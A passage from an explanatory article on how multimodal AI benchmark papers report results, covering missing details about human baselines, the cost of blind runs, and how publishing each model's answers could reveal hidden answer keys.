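Current practice falls far short of the recommendations. Of the 101 benchmark papers that Kang and colleagues checked, 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. These details can change whether a model appears to beat people. In their experiment, 13 of 20 models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who knew the question and had unlimited time. The recommendations date from November 2026,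 so it is too early to tell whether benchmark designers will adopt them.

### Objections to longer reports

Publishing extra figures takes money and space. A blind run puts every question to every model a second time, and providers of commercial models charge for each one. But text is cheaper to process than images, and a majority baseline or a table of answer frequencies needs no model at all. Yang and colleagues published blind results for every model they tested on VSI-Bench, most of them in an appendix. Page limits restrict the main text, where even MMMU's ordinary results did not all fit, but they don't apply to online files.

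The objection that nobody agrees on the question types is harder to answer. VQA v2's types depend on the answer, GQA's on the form or subject of the question, and MMMU's on the academic discipline. Publishing each model's answer to every question would let readers group the questions as they like and calculate the intervals for the vision-blind gap. Toolkits already save these answers, though Degtiarev and colleagues complain that leaderboards reduce them to one score and discard the rest. *RAMP* also records the exact prompt, the model version and the model's raw scores for the possible answers. Publishing model answers is difficult for benchmarks that keep the correct answers secret, because anyone who knows how a model replied to a yes/no question and whether it was right also knows the correct answer.

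Papers often measure accuracy in different ways, which weakens the best argument for reporting a single number, that people can compare it at a glance. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* publishes two sets of results for each of eight benchmarks, one using the benchmark's official prompt and scoring and the other using a prompt and scoring common to all eight. Longer reports can also keep the headline score. Writing "70% (60% blind)" adds one number, which readers who only want a ranking can ignore.
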